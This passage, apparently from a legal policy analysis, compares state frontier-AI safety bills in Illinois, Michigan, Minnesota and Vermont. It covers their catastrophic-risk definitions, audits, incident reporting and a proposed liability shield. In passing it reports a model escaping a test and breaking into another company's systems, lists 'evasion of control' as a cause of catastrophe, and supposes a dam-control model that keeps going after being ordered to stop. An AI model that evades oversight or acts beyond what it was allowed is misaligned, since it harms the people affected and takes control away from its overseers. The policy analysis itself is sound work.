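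The engrossed text of May 21 omits the passage, so one of the last two amendments must have removed it. Perhaps somebody noticed the problem, or open-weight developers and their critics could not agree on a replacement. Without the passage, the act does not settle who is responsible when someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable model and uses it to help make a nerve agent. The original developer's "development" of the model may still have materially contributed to the harm, and the state could argue that a careful developer would have foreseen the alteration.

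In two weeks, legislators renegotiated the audits, the deadlines, the secrecy rules and the meaning of "frontier developer". The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in SB 3312, both of these amendments and the enacted act. The final act dropped two provisions taken from California, ILCompute and a yearly review limited to three definitions. The emergency management agency must instead publish an annual report from 2029 with any "recommended updates to this Act", which could include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk.

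### How the Illinois additions depend on the definition

Latham & Watkins find no counterpart to the audit in California's or New York's law. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers safety plans, transparency reports and false statements. These all concern catastrophic risk, so the act's definition of that term also limits the audit. An auditor could object if a company broke a promise to test its models for help with nerve agents, but would have no grounds under the act to object that the company never considered conventional explosives or election manipulation, because neither is a listed cause. The audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

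The delayed dates create a gap in 2027. Starting January 1 of that year, when the act takes effect, a large developer that releases a new model must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety plan. But Illinois does not require a plan until 2028, so a developer without one could argue that it has nothing to summarize. The gap will probably have little effect, because California already requires the same companies to have such plans.

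Illinois adds less to California's whistleblower protections than summaries suggest. The California Legislature's own digest of SB 53 describes an internal process through which employees "may anonymously disclose" dangers, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's anonymous internal reporting channel as an improvement on California's law. Illinois does add its emergency management agency to the list of bodies that employees can go to. But its protection covers only risks from frontier models, because it follows much of California's whistleblower chapter without the chapter's separate, wider definition of catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports that a smaller model could help someone make a weapon may have protection under SB 53, but in Illinois would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act or on showing that the company had broken the law.

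The enacted act also has a faulty cross-reference. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but whistleblower reports fall under Section 20, and Section 30 deals with duties under other laws. Read literally, the exemption protects nothing, and a journalist could ask the state for an employee's warning about catastrophic risk. A court would probably correct the mistake. The error was already in the second amendment, and both chambers passed the bill without fixing it.

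Illinois's limit on local rules differs from California's, which covers only the management of catastrophic risk. The Illinois clause declares the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" an exclusive power of the state and does not mention catastrophic risk. A Chicago ordinance requiring frontier models to tell users they are not human would fall outside a ban like California's, but the Illinois clause would probably block it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the clause as a ban on local regulation of AI, which is too broad because the text covers only frontier models. The act presumably would not stop Chicago from regulating a small company's hiring software.

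Illinois also added a requirement unrelated to catastrophe. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and paid a share of the cost of administering the act. This applies however safe the developer's models are.

### Child safety beside catastrophe

Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, builds on California's frontier AI law and copies its definition of catastrophic risk word for word, except for two missing phrases. The bill dates from early 2026. Representative Daniel Didech, who later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315, introduced its House counterpart, HB 4705. Where California's list begins with a model "doing any of the following", SB 3261 has "doing the following", and it also drops "any of" from the introduction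 to the exclusions. Both lists still have "or" before the last item, which weakens any argument a developer might make that a model must now do all three listed things. The bill drops "any of" and "all of" from its other definitions too, so this looks like a drafter's habit.

Two definitions are new. "Child safety risk" is the material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing either of two harms: death or bodily injury to that minor, including by self-harm, or damage to mental health that amounts to severe emotional distress. "Covered risk" means "a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk".

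The definition of child safety risk has no mass-casualty threshold. If a chatbot with four million users encourages a fifteen-year-old to injure herself and she does, that one injury is enough, provided a person who had sent the same messages would have been at least reckless. The definition of catastrophic risk could never cover this case. The definition of child safety risk also has none of California's exclusions, so a company could not defend itself by showing that the same advice was on a public website. From the definition of catastrophic risk, the drafters did borrow the test of what the conduct would be if a human had done it.

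"Covered risk" then replaces "catastrophic risk" in two of the law's main duties. The published plan becomes a "public safety and child protection plan" that must address covered risks, and companies may not make false or misleading statements about them. A company can therefore break the same rule by misleading the public about biological weapons or self-harm. SB 3261 extends that rule to misleading omissions, which SB 53 does not mention.

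But the bill is stricter about catastrophic risk than about child safety. A large developer's plan would have to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and the developer could not use or deploy a model that would pose such a risk. New York gave up a similar ban. A company would have to assess, disclose and try to reduce a child safety risk, but it could still release a chatbot that posed one. The bill also counts severe emotional distress as a child safety risk, but only death or bodily injury to a minor as a "child safety incident" that the company must report.

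The child safety duties were meant to reach smaller companies. They apply to a "large chatbot provider" with annual revenue of at least $25 million, a twentieth of the threshold for large frontier developers, if its chatbot has at least a million monthly users and minors are likely to use it. But the definition of child safety risk seems to exclude many of these companies' products, because it covers only a frontier developer's model in a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". A company that sells an AI companion for teenagers, built on a model licensed from an AI lab, could have a duty to assess child safety risks even though its product could not pose one under the bill's definition. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, because companion apps are an obvious target for a child safety law.

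SB 3261 also expanded SB 53's list of incidents that developers must report. A loss of control would count even without an injury if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, would plausibly meet that standard. The theft or accidental release of a model's weights would count even if nobody was harmed. SB 315 uses California's narrower list.

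HB 4705 went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026). Illinois then enacted the bill that dealt only with catastrophe. Combining catastrophe and chatbot safety in one bill has political appeal, since voters who find engineered plagues remote may know a teenager who confides in a chatbot. But it also gives opponents two subjects to object to, and it brings in chatbot companies that a law limited to frontier AI would not cover.

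### Other states

Bills in Utah (HB 286), Nebraska (LB 1083) and Tennessee (HB 1898) also covered both child safety and catastrophe. The White House opposed Utah's bill. Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, which implies that none of these three bills had become such a law by then.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals describes Massachusetts's S. 2630 as reproducing California's text. That makes the bill a likely copy, but "reproducing" could mean anything from a verbatim definition to a similar set of duties, and law firms' summaries of Illinois's act show how easily a paraphrase changes a definition. Virginia's HB 713 and SB 365 and Connecticut's 2026 frontier provisions may also be copies, but only comparing their definitions with California's could confirm that.

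The table below covers the Illinois bills, with the last action recorded for each.

| Bill | Date | Grade of copying | Words changed in the definition | Matter added to California's law | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 4799 | Filed February 2, 2026 | Takes the title of California's act; definition not graded | Not graded | Incident reports go to the attorney general | Referred to House Rules Committee, February 6, 2026 |
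| SB 3312 | Introduced February 3, 2026 | Verbatim | Numerals and list format only | Very little; ILCompute replaces CalCompute | Returned to Senate Assignments Committee, May 22, 2026 |
| SB 3261 (House counterpart HB 4705) | Early 2026 | Verbatim | "any of" dropped twice | Child safety risk, covered risk, a ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk, wider incident reporting | HB 4705 returned to House Rules Committee, March 27, 2026 |
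| SB 315 (Public Act 104-0538) | Definition added by amendment filed May 11, 2026 | Verbatim | Numerals and list format only | Annual audits, 72-hour reporting, machine-readable summaries, ownership statements | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

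## Which bills use the older 100-casualty threshold?

Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668 set the threshold at more than 100 casualties, close to the figure in New York's original RAISE Act. Both date from the first half of 2025, before California chose 50, and neither has become law. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), also uses a figure of 100, but to limit developers' liability. Minnesota's HF 4532 copies much of the original RAISE Act but lowers the number to 25. Vermont's H.341 mentions the same weapons without defining a catastrophe.

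| Bill | Defined term | People killed or injured | Financial damage | Listed causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3506, February 2025 | Critical risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapon; cyberattack; crime with limited human intervention; evasion of control |
| Illinois HB 3506, amended March 2025 | Critical risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | The same, without evasion of control |
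| Michigan HB 4668, June 2025 | Critical risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapon; cyberattack; crime with limited human intervention |
| Minnesota HF 4532, March 2026 | Critical harm | 25 or more | At least $1 million | CBRN weapon; crime with no meaningful human intervention |
| Vermont H.341, February 2025 | None | None | None | None |

### The Illinois definition

Representative Daniel Didech filed HB 3506 on February 7, 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, as introduced, defines critical risk as a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" that a developer's development, storage or deployment of a foundation model will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" also qualifies. The harm must come about in one of four ways:

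- the "creation and release" of a CBRN weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime under the state's criminal code if a human committed it, provided the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- evasion of the control of the model's developer or user.

The cyberattack entry is broader than California's because it also covers attacks that a human hacker directs. The crime entry is broader too, covering arson and many other offences that California's list omits.

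The weapons entry does not require expert-level help, but it joins "creation" and "release" with "and", while California uses "or". If a group stole a finished canister of nerve agent and asked a model how to disperse it, the developer could argue that the entry does not apply because its model did not help create the weapon.

The introduced bill also has no single-incident rule, so the casualties of several linked attacks could count together. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), filed on March 18, requires the harm to come through "an incident" of a listed type. A developer could then argue that each attack is a separate incident, though the argument is weaker without California's word "single".

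As in California, the definition in HB 3506 determined what a published safety plan had to cover. The bill also required a public risk report at least every 90 days and a yearly outside audit, with a penalty of up to $1 million for violations. The introduced version applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model using at least $100 million worth of computing power, a threshold based on cost rather than the number of computing operations.

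### Harm that another person inflicts

Under HB 3506, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counts only if the developer's activities "make it substantially easier or more likely for the actor to inflict the harm". To apply this rule, a court would compare the attack with what the same attacker could have done without the developer's model.

Suppose four people with no scientific training try to make a nerve agent, and a model corrects their method until it works. The model has made the attack substantially easier. It would not have done so if the group's leader were an experienced chemist who used it only to translate a label. The words "or more likely" cover other cases, for example a model that gives no technical help but persuades a hesitant member to go ahead.

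HB 3506 lacks California's exclusion for public information, but this rule covers some of the same cases. A model that repeats a well-known handbook probably adds little to what an attacker could already do. But a model that takes seconds to gather scattered public facts that would have taken the attacker months to find may make an attack substantially easier. In that case, the developer would have a better argument under California's exclusion than under HB 3506.

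The rule is also less favourable to developers than the one in New York's June 2025 text, because it does not depend on whether the attack was probable or preventable.

The intervening-actor rule determines which attacks count as critical risks, and so which ones a developer must plan for, but it does not itself make the developer liable for an attack. HB 3506 also lists considerations for deciding whether a developer breached its existing common-law duty of reasonable care toward critical risks, including the quality of its safety plan, how its precautions compared with those of similar developers, and whether the benefit to society outweighed the risk. Either side in a negligence suit could therefore have used the quality of the plan as evidence.

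The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) contains nearly the same intervening-actor rule as Illinois, but oddly makes it the fourth item in the list of incidents, after weapons, cyberattacks and crimes. In Illinois, the rule is a separate sentence that limits the whole definition. Since any one item on Michigan's list is enough, a prosecutor could argue that a terrorist's chemical attack qualifies under the first item, without meeting the "substantially easier" test. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the fourth item with no purpose.

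### Michigan's threshold is $1 billion

The text of HB 4668 sets the dollar threshold at "$1,000,000,000.00", but some summaries of the bill get it wrong. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025) and Gander Newsroom put it at $100 million. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), by the legislature's own staff at the House Fiscal Agency, puts it at "$1.0 million". MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, an account of a House Judiciary Committee hearing, correctly gives $1 billion.

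The $100 million figure may come from the bill's definition of a "large developer", which requires a company to have built a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power and, within the past 12 months, used at least $100 million of computing power on one or more such models. A reporter could easily have mistaken this spending threshold for the damage threshold. The fiscal agency abbreviates all the bill's large sums in millions, so it seems to have made its error when converting a number with many zeros.

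With a $1 million threshold, a ransomware attack on one medium-sized company could count as a critical risk, and developers would have to plan for ordinary cybercrime. Very few attacks would reach a $1 billion threshold on financial damage alone.

MIRS makes a different error about the bill's scope. The bill applies only to companies that meet both spending tests, but MIRS describes the tests as alternatives. Under that reading, a start-up that had trained a single $6 million model would be covered.

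### Where Michigan's wording came from

The International Association of Privacy Professionals places Michigan's bill near New York's original RAISE Act, and Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) calls the New York bill "similar legislation". Michigan requires more than 100 casualties and New York required at least 100, so the casualty thresholds differ only if an attack harms exactly 100 people. Both bills also count damage to rights in money and cover a wide range of crimes.

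Michigan's definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk that a large developer's development, storage, or deployment", which is much closer to California's SB 53 than to anything in New York's definition. The amended Illinois bill has the same words, and it is a likelier source for the rest of Michigan's text than SB 53 or New York's definition.

Michigan's drafters almost certainly worked from the Illinois bill as amended on March 18, 2025, or from a draft on which the amendment was based. The amendment replaced "non-trivial" with "material" and "developer" with "large developer", added the two spending tests, and required that a cyberattack be "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Michigan's bill, three months later, has the same wording and spending tests, and it lists the same twelve subjects for a safety plan in the same order.

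Michigan's HB 4668 cannot have copied the safety-plan provisions of California's SB 53, because California did not add those until July 2025. MultiState reported that the definition in California's bill at that point also began with a "foreseeable and material risk" and still had the 100-person threshold. The wording of the two bills therefore seems to come from a common source. One possible source is the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind SB 53. Its senior policy analyst, Andrew Doris, testified for HB 4668 at the hearing that MIRS covered.

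New York may have influenced Michigan indirectly, through Illinois. The March amendment in Illinois directed developers to consider whether someone could run a model with "increased computational resources", a phrase that also appears in Minnesota's copy of New York's RAISE Act. But the New York State Senate's first print of the act defined most frontier models by 10^26 computing operations as well as by cost, and neither Illinois nor Michigan adopted that test.

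The introduced Illinois bill's definition of "employee" refers to "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", but the bill does not define any of those terms. They were central to an older bill, California's vetoed SB 1047, so a drafter probably reused its whistleblower provisions and overlooked the undefined terms. The March amendment removed them.

### Minnesota's 25 people and $1 million

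Minnesota's *HF 4532* (2026) contains a weapons-based definition. It takes its title from New York's RAISE Act and uses that act's original term, critical harm. The first cause of critical harm it lists is the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. The second is conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human committed it. Developers must test for evasion of control, but the bill does not list it as a cause.

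Minnesota's bill sets far lower thresholds than New York's. It requires 25 deaths or injuries, including mental injuries, or $1 million in damage. An AI agent that handles a small firm's payments might take $1.1 million from customers' accounts on its own, in a way that would be theft if an employee did it. The bill would count this as a critical harm, though people wouldn't ordinarily call it a catastrophe.

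The bill also applies to nearly everyone who builds a model. It defines a developer as any person who has trained an AI model, with no minimum for computing power or revenue, and its definition of a model includes statistical techniques. A bakery chain that trained a small model to forecast bread sales would have to write and publish a safety plan before using it. The plan would have to describe how the chain tests whether the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from nuclear weapons.

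Minnesota's bill would ban deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the limits in New York's amended act. The bill lacks New York's special conditions for harm caused by another person, so a developer would have fewer arguments against liability if a terrorist used its model to cause harm.

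The bill adds a private right to sue, but its wording may make that right unusable. Anyone injured by a violation of "this section" could claim damages, but that section covers only enforcement, and the developer's duties are in the section before it. The attorney general's clause refers to the earlier section by number, so the wording is probably a mistake. A court might correct it, but a developer facing a large claim would have a strong reason to insist on the literal text.

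Minnesota's *SF 4509* (2026), the Senate companion to Representative Katie Jones's HF 4532, has the same text and the same faulty reference. Its sponsors introduced it on March 17, and the House bill followed on March 23. By then New York's legislature had already voted to replace the original RAISE Act, including the definition that the Minnesota bills copy.

Both bills stalled and have been effectively dead since Minnesota's regular session ended in May. According to track.mn's *HF4532*, the House sent its version to the Commerce Finance and Policy Committee on the day it was introduced and has taken no action since. The last entry for the Senate bill is the addition of a co-author on April 7.

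### Vermont regulates dangerous models, not catastrophes

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025) has no weapons-based definition of catastrophe. It mentions CBRN weapons in its definition of a "dual-use foundational model", a general-purpose model with at least 10 billion parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to economic security or public safety. Its examples of such tasks are making it much easier for nonexperts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

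A model can meet this definition even if it is unlikely to cause any casualties, because the test concerns its abilities. Once a system qualifies as "inherently dangerous", its developer and deployer must take reasonable care to avoid a wider range of harms than the definition covers, including crimes, discrimination, damaged reputations and copyright violations. Consumers could sue for damages.

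The reference to weapons also has little effect on which systems H.341 covers. The bill classifies all generative AI systems as "inherently dangerous", whatever they can do, so it would already cover a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The House sent H.341 to its Committee on Commerce and Economic Development on February 25, 2025. The bill never left the committee, and BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) marks it as dead on May 29, 2026.

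### Which text first listed evasion of control?

In February 2025, HB 3506 listed "evading the control of its developer or user" among the causes of catastrophe, and the final text of California's SB 53 uses almost the same phrase. CSIS credits SB 53 with adding loss of control first, which is correct only among enacted laws.

SB 53 was introduced first, on January 7, 2025, but LegiScan shows that the Senate Rules Committee sent it to policy committees only after its author amended it on February 27. That pattern is typical of placeholder bills, which legislators introduce to meet a deadline and fill in later. Illinois's text was public before that amendment, since AGORA's *Illinois HB 3506 (AI Safety and Security Protocol Act)* (2025) includes a copy collected on February 19. Unless California's January version already defined the term, Illinois's bill came first by 20 days.

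Such a short interval does not show that California copied Illinois, since the same advisers may well have given both states a draft before either bill was public. By the spring, SB 53 also used the term "critical risk". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version lists evasion of developers' oversight, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of advanced models.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 grouped evasion of human control with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks before either bill did. Vermont's definition of a dual-use model closely follows the order's. The order treated evasion as a dangerous ability, while HB 3506 made it a way a catastrophe could happen.

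Illinois removed evasion of control from the listed causes after about six weeks. The March amendment instead required developers to explain how their tests account for it. The drafters may have thought the entry redundant, since their crime clause already covered most of what an escaped model might do. Michigan followed the amended version.

The two entries overlap only partly, though. Suppose a model that runs a dam misreads its instructions, keeps going after its operator orders it to stop, and floods a town. A person who did the same by mistake might not have committed a crime, so the amended definition might not cover the flood, but the February version would. California needed the entry more because it listed only four crimes besides cyberattacks.

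### How the Illinois and Michigan bills stalled

HB 3506 won a committee vote 7 to 4 on March 20, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025). Didech filed another amendment on April 8, but three days later the bill went back to the House Rules Committee because it had missed a deadline. The only later entry records a new co-sponsor in January 2026. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

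HB 3506 stalled five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law cannot be the reason. In early 2026 Didech introduced HB 4705, which uses California's definition instead of his own, probably because SB 53 had become law. He then sponsored SB 315 in the House.

SB 315 appears to take its definition of catastrophe from California, but some of its audit requirements may come from HB 3506, an older Illinois bill. HB 3506 required a yearly audit that reported "instances of noncompliance", and its March amendment required auditors to bring in people with technical expertise in model safety. The 2026 amendments to SB 315 included both requirements, although legislators later softened the first.

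Michigan's HB 4668 has moved between committees without a vote on its passage. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) for September 11, 2025 records that the Judiciary Committee voted 10–0 to send the bill to the Communications and Technology Committee, without recommending that it pass. A week later the bill moved to Regulatory Reform, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The latest action in LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) is a referral back to Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

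The Michigan Chamber's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) called the Michigan bill's requirements impractical, warned of harm to open-source projects and asked for a federal law instead. The Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank, predicted that the proposed laws would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia. Neither criticised the 100-person threshold or the list of causes.

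At the hearing that MIRS covered, Representative Kelly Breen asked about conflicts with federal law, given the Trump administration's opposition to state AI rules. Doris replied that his group would support the same bill in Congress, but he thought Congress had been too slow.

These objections apply equally to SB 315, which also includes audits and passed the Illinois House with no votes against it, so they are weak evidence that the older definition itself was unpopular. No state had yet enacted the definition in HB 3506 and HB 4668, while the one in SB 315 was already law in California and New York.

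## Can the same definition be used to limit developers' liability?

Illinois's SB 3444 would have used a weapons-based definition to decide which disasters an AI developer would not have to pay for. If a frontier model had helped terrorists kill 150 people with a pathogen, the victims' families could not have won damages from the developer for carelessness alone, as long as the developer had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on February 4, 2026. OpenAI supported it at first, but it never left committee.

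### What a developer had to do

The bill's definition of "critical harm" is close to the one in New York's June 2025 text. It covers cases where a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in property". The harm must occur through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or through conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human committed it. The bill omits New York's extra conditions for harm that another person inflicts, as well as all of California's exclusions.

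Under the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report on the model at the time of release.

The bill does not define "recklessly". In ordinary legal usage, a company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it, and negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, whether or not it noticed the risk. The shield would therefore have removed liability for negligence, the obvious claim to bring against a company whose carelessness helped somebody else commit an attack. It would also have removed any strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove fault.

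The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, safeguards, the security of model weights, and "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors. SB 3444 sets no standard for the quality of these, and developers may redact trade secrets. HB 3506, the older Illinois bill, would have let a court weigh the quality of a safety plan when deciding whether a developer had been negligent, whereas under SB 3444 a developer could have defeated the negligence claim with even a mediocre plan.

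The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor a model after release, but the liability shield depends on whether the developer followed the protocol "prior to the release". A company that stopped monitoring a week after release could argue that it still qualified. But a developer whose unreleased model escaped during testing would have no transparency report on that model, so it would need another way to qualify.

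One such way is an exemption for similar models. A developer need not publish either document if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it evaluated earlier "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". This would spare companies writing a new report for every minor update. It might also protect a company that had tested the earlier model but published nothing about it, unless a court decided that a "substantially similar" evaluation includes publication.

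Under the Illinois bill, a developer that publishes no safety plan breaks no rule and only loses the liability shield. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that the bill requires a public safety plan but has no measure to enforce this, though strictly the plan is only a condition of the shield.

### Qualifying through Europe, Washington or another state

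A developer with a protocol similar to the one in the bill could also qualify for the shield by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The shield depends on that agreement, and the bill does not specify what happens if the developer later breaks the European rules.

The developer could instead sign an agreement with a US federal agency. Under the agreement, the developer would have to give the agency access to its frontier models for research, help the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of public models. The developer would certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had such an agreement. A false certification would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

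A developer that takes either of these two routes "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also contains the condition about intentional and reckless conduct. Because of this drafting problem, a reckless developer with a federal agreement might be immune if the text is read literally. A court would probably reject that reading, since "complied" describes meeting a duty, such as publishing a report, rather than having a particular state of mind.

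The bill's most generous route to immunity is in its last section, which treats a developer as compliant if it follows another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and model reports. If a court had accepted that law as substantially similar, they could have had immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

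### A broader definition gives more immunity

Broadening the definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53 gives developers more risks to plan for and more incidents to report, but broadening it in Illinois's SB 3444 would leave victims with fewer claims against developers. California's legislators made SB 53 stricter when they lowered the threshold in their draft from 100 casualties to 50. The same change to SB 3444 would have extended its liability shield to smaller attacks.

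Exclusions also have the opposite effect in a liability shield. California's exclusion for public information spares a developer from planning for some risks. If SB 3444 had contained it, a developer whose model repeated a published handbook could not have used the shield, because the resulting attack would not have been a critical harm. SB 3444 also has no single-incident rule, so a developer might add together the casualties of several linked attacks to reach 100, and it covers crimes that require only negligence, while HB 3506 required at least gross negligence. Either choice would have made a transparency law more demanding, but in SB 3444 both favour the developer.

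In a liability suit, each side would have to argue the opposite of what it would argue under a transparency law. Suppose an AI system controlling drones burns down $2 billion worth of warehouses. Under New York's June 2025 definition, the developer would want to show that a human had directed the drones, because the fire would then not be a critical harm. Under SB 3444, it would want to show that no human had directed them, because the warehouse owners could then recover nothing from a developer that was merely negligent.

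In a weapons case, the victims would also have to prove part of the developer's defence. To win damages, they would need evidence that the model contributed to the attack. But if they proved that it had materially enabled the attack, and enough people were hurt, the harm would be one the shield covers.

### An attack that kills 150 people and one that kills 40

Suppose a group uses a frontier model's advice to grow and release a pathogen. The developer published both documents and followed its protocol, but carelessly failed to notice that its safeguards did not work in some languages.

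If the attack kills 150 people, it is a critical harm, and the families' negligence claim against the developer fails. They could still sue the attackers, who probably have little money. They could also sue another company that was at fault, such as one that had built the model into its own laboratory software, because the bill protects only those who have trained or begun training a frontier model. The bill does not distinguish between private plaintiffs and the state, so Illinois presumably could not recover the cost of its emergency response from the developer either.

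The families could win against the developer if they proved it was reckless, perhaps with internal emails showing that executives knew about the faulty safeguards and released the model anyway. The documents that qualify the developer for the liability shield might help the families. A transparency report that mentions a biological risk is evidence that the developer knew of it, although the same report could show that the developer took the risk seriously.

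Now suppose the attack kills 40 people, seriously injures 30 and does little property damage. The total is 70, so this is not a critical harm and the shield does not apply. Survivors and the families of the dead could sue the developer for negligence, as they could without the bill. To win, they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the attack.

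The threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together and has a separate test for property damage, so the number of deaths alone does not determine who can sue.

| Attack | Critical harm? | Negligence suit against a developer that meets the publication conditions | Suit against a reckless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 dead | Yes | Shield blocks it | Can proceed |
| 40 dead, 30 seriously injured, little property damage | No | Can proceed | Can proceed |
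| 40 dead, 60 seriously injured, little property damage | Yes | Shield blocks it | Can proceed |
| 40 dead, nobody else seriously injured, $1.2 billion in property damage | Yes | Shield blocks it | Can proceed |

The families of the same 40 people could therefore lose their claims because 30 more survivors were seriously injured. The developer's lawyers would have a reason to argue that borderline injuries were serious, and the bill neither defines "serious injury" nor sets a date for counting the victims. If the bill had used California's threshold of more than 50 casualties, the shield would have covered every attack in the table.

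### Who supported the shield

The bill was "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Cutinello (2026) in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, an account of an April 9 hearing. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes the same words to the bill's sponsor. OpenAI testified for the bill, and Munis quotes a company spokesperson who told Wired that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

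Anthropic opposed the bill and instead supported SB 3261, the bill on catastrophe and child safety. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Fortune that the bill Anthropic opposed was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the shield, which would not have covered reckless developers or smaller disasters, though it would have covered the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

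Supporters argued mainly for consistency between jurisdictions. OpenAI later said it had backed SB 3444 partly because the bill offered a path towards harmonizing state rules with emerging national standards. At the April hearing, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, warned more generally that a patchwork of state laws burdens smaller companies and that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier". The bill's acceptance of European, federal and other states' rules does address that problem, but it would have done so equally well without the immunity. Immunity that other states lacked would also have created a new difference between Illinois and them.

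OpenAI had already asked for similar treatment in August 2025, when its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom that companies following federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from California's rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical commentary by nomadsvagabonds, calls this "regulatory arbitrage". The letter, as the commentary describes it, concerned compliance with state regulations, whereas SB 3444 would have protected companies from paying for deaths and injuries.

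A better argument for the shield itself is that one attack could produce claims large enough to bankrupt a developer, and that an offer of immunity gives companies a reason to publish safety plans voluntarily. But California already required such plans from the largest developers, so Illinois would have given up its residents' claims mostly in exchange for documents that those developers already had to produce.

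Two law professors made related criticisms to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable regardless of fault, not only when they act with intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, objected to giving developers "near total protection" in exchange for meeting a weak publication requirement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Transformer, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

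### OpenAI's retreat and the end of the bill

In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that some people had mistaken the company's silence about that provision for an endorsement.

This explanation is hard to accept, because the bill does almost nothing apart from creating the safe harbor. The sections on protocols and transparency reports only set out what a developer must do "in order to satisfy" the conditions for immunity. Without the immunity, the bill would give developers no reason to write either document. A company that supported the bill for its contribution to safety was therefore supporting immunity as the incentive.

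A reader suggested another explanation in a comment on Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), an Illinois politics site's post that reprinted part of Transformer's report. The reader said that sponsors file bills with their best-case language to leave room for negotiation. That is possible, but the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no amendment that would have softened the shield. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. BillTrack50 (2026) records no later action. Like HB 3506, SB 3444 will lapse in January 2027.

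OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which became law. Legislators amended it to state that it does not create a way for private citizens to sue and that only the attorney general can seek its penalties (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Scott Wiener made a similar promise about California's SB 53 in July 2025, ending a social media post about his amendments with "No liability", as MultiState reported. Declining to create a new right to sue does not shield developers from existing kinds of claims. Under SB 315, victims of a biological attack cannot sue a developer for breaking the act, but they can still sue it for negligence, however many people the attack kills.

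## Why did the wording spread, and what does copying cost?

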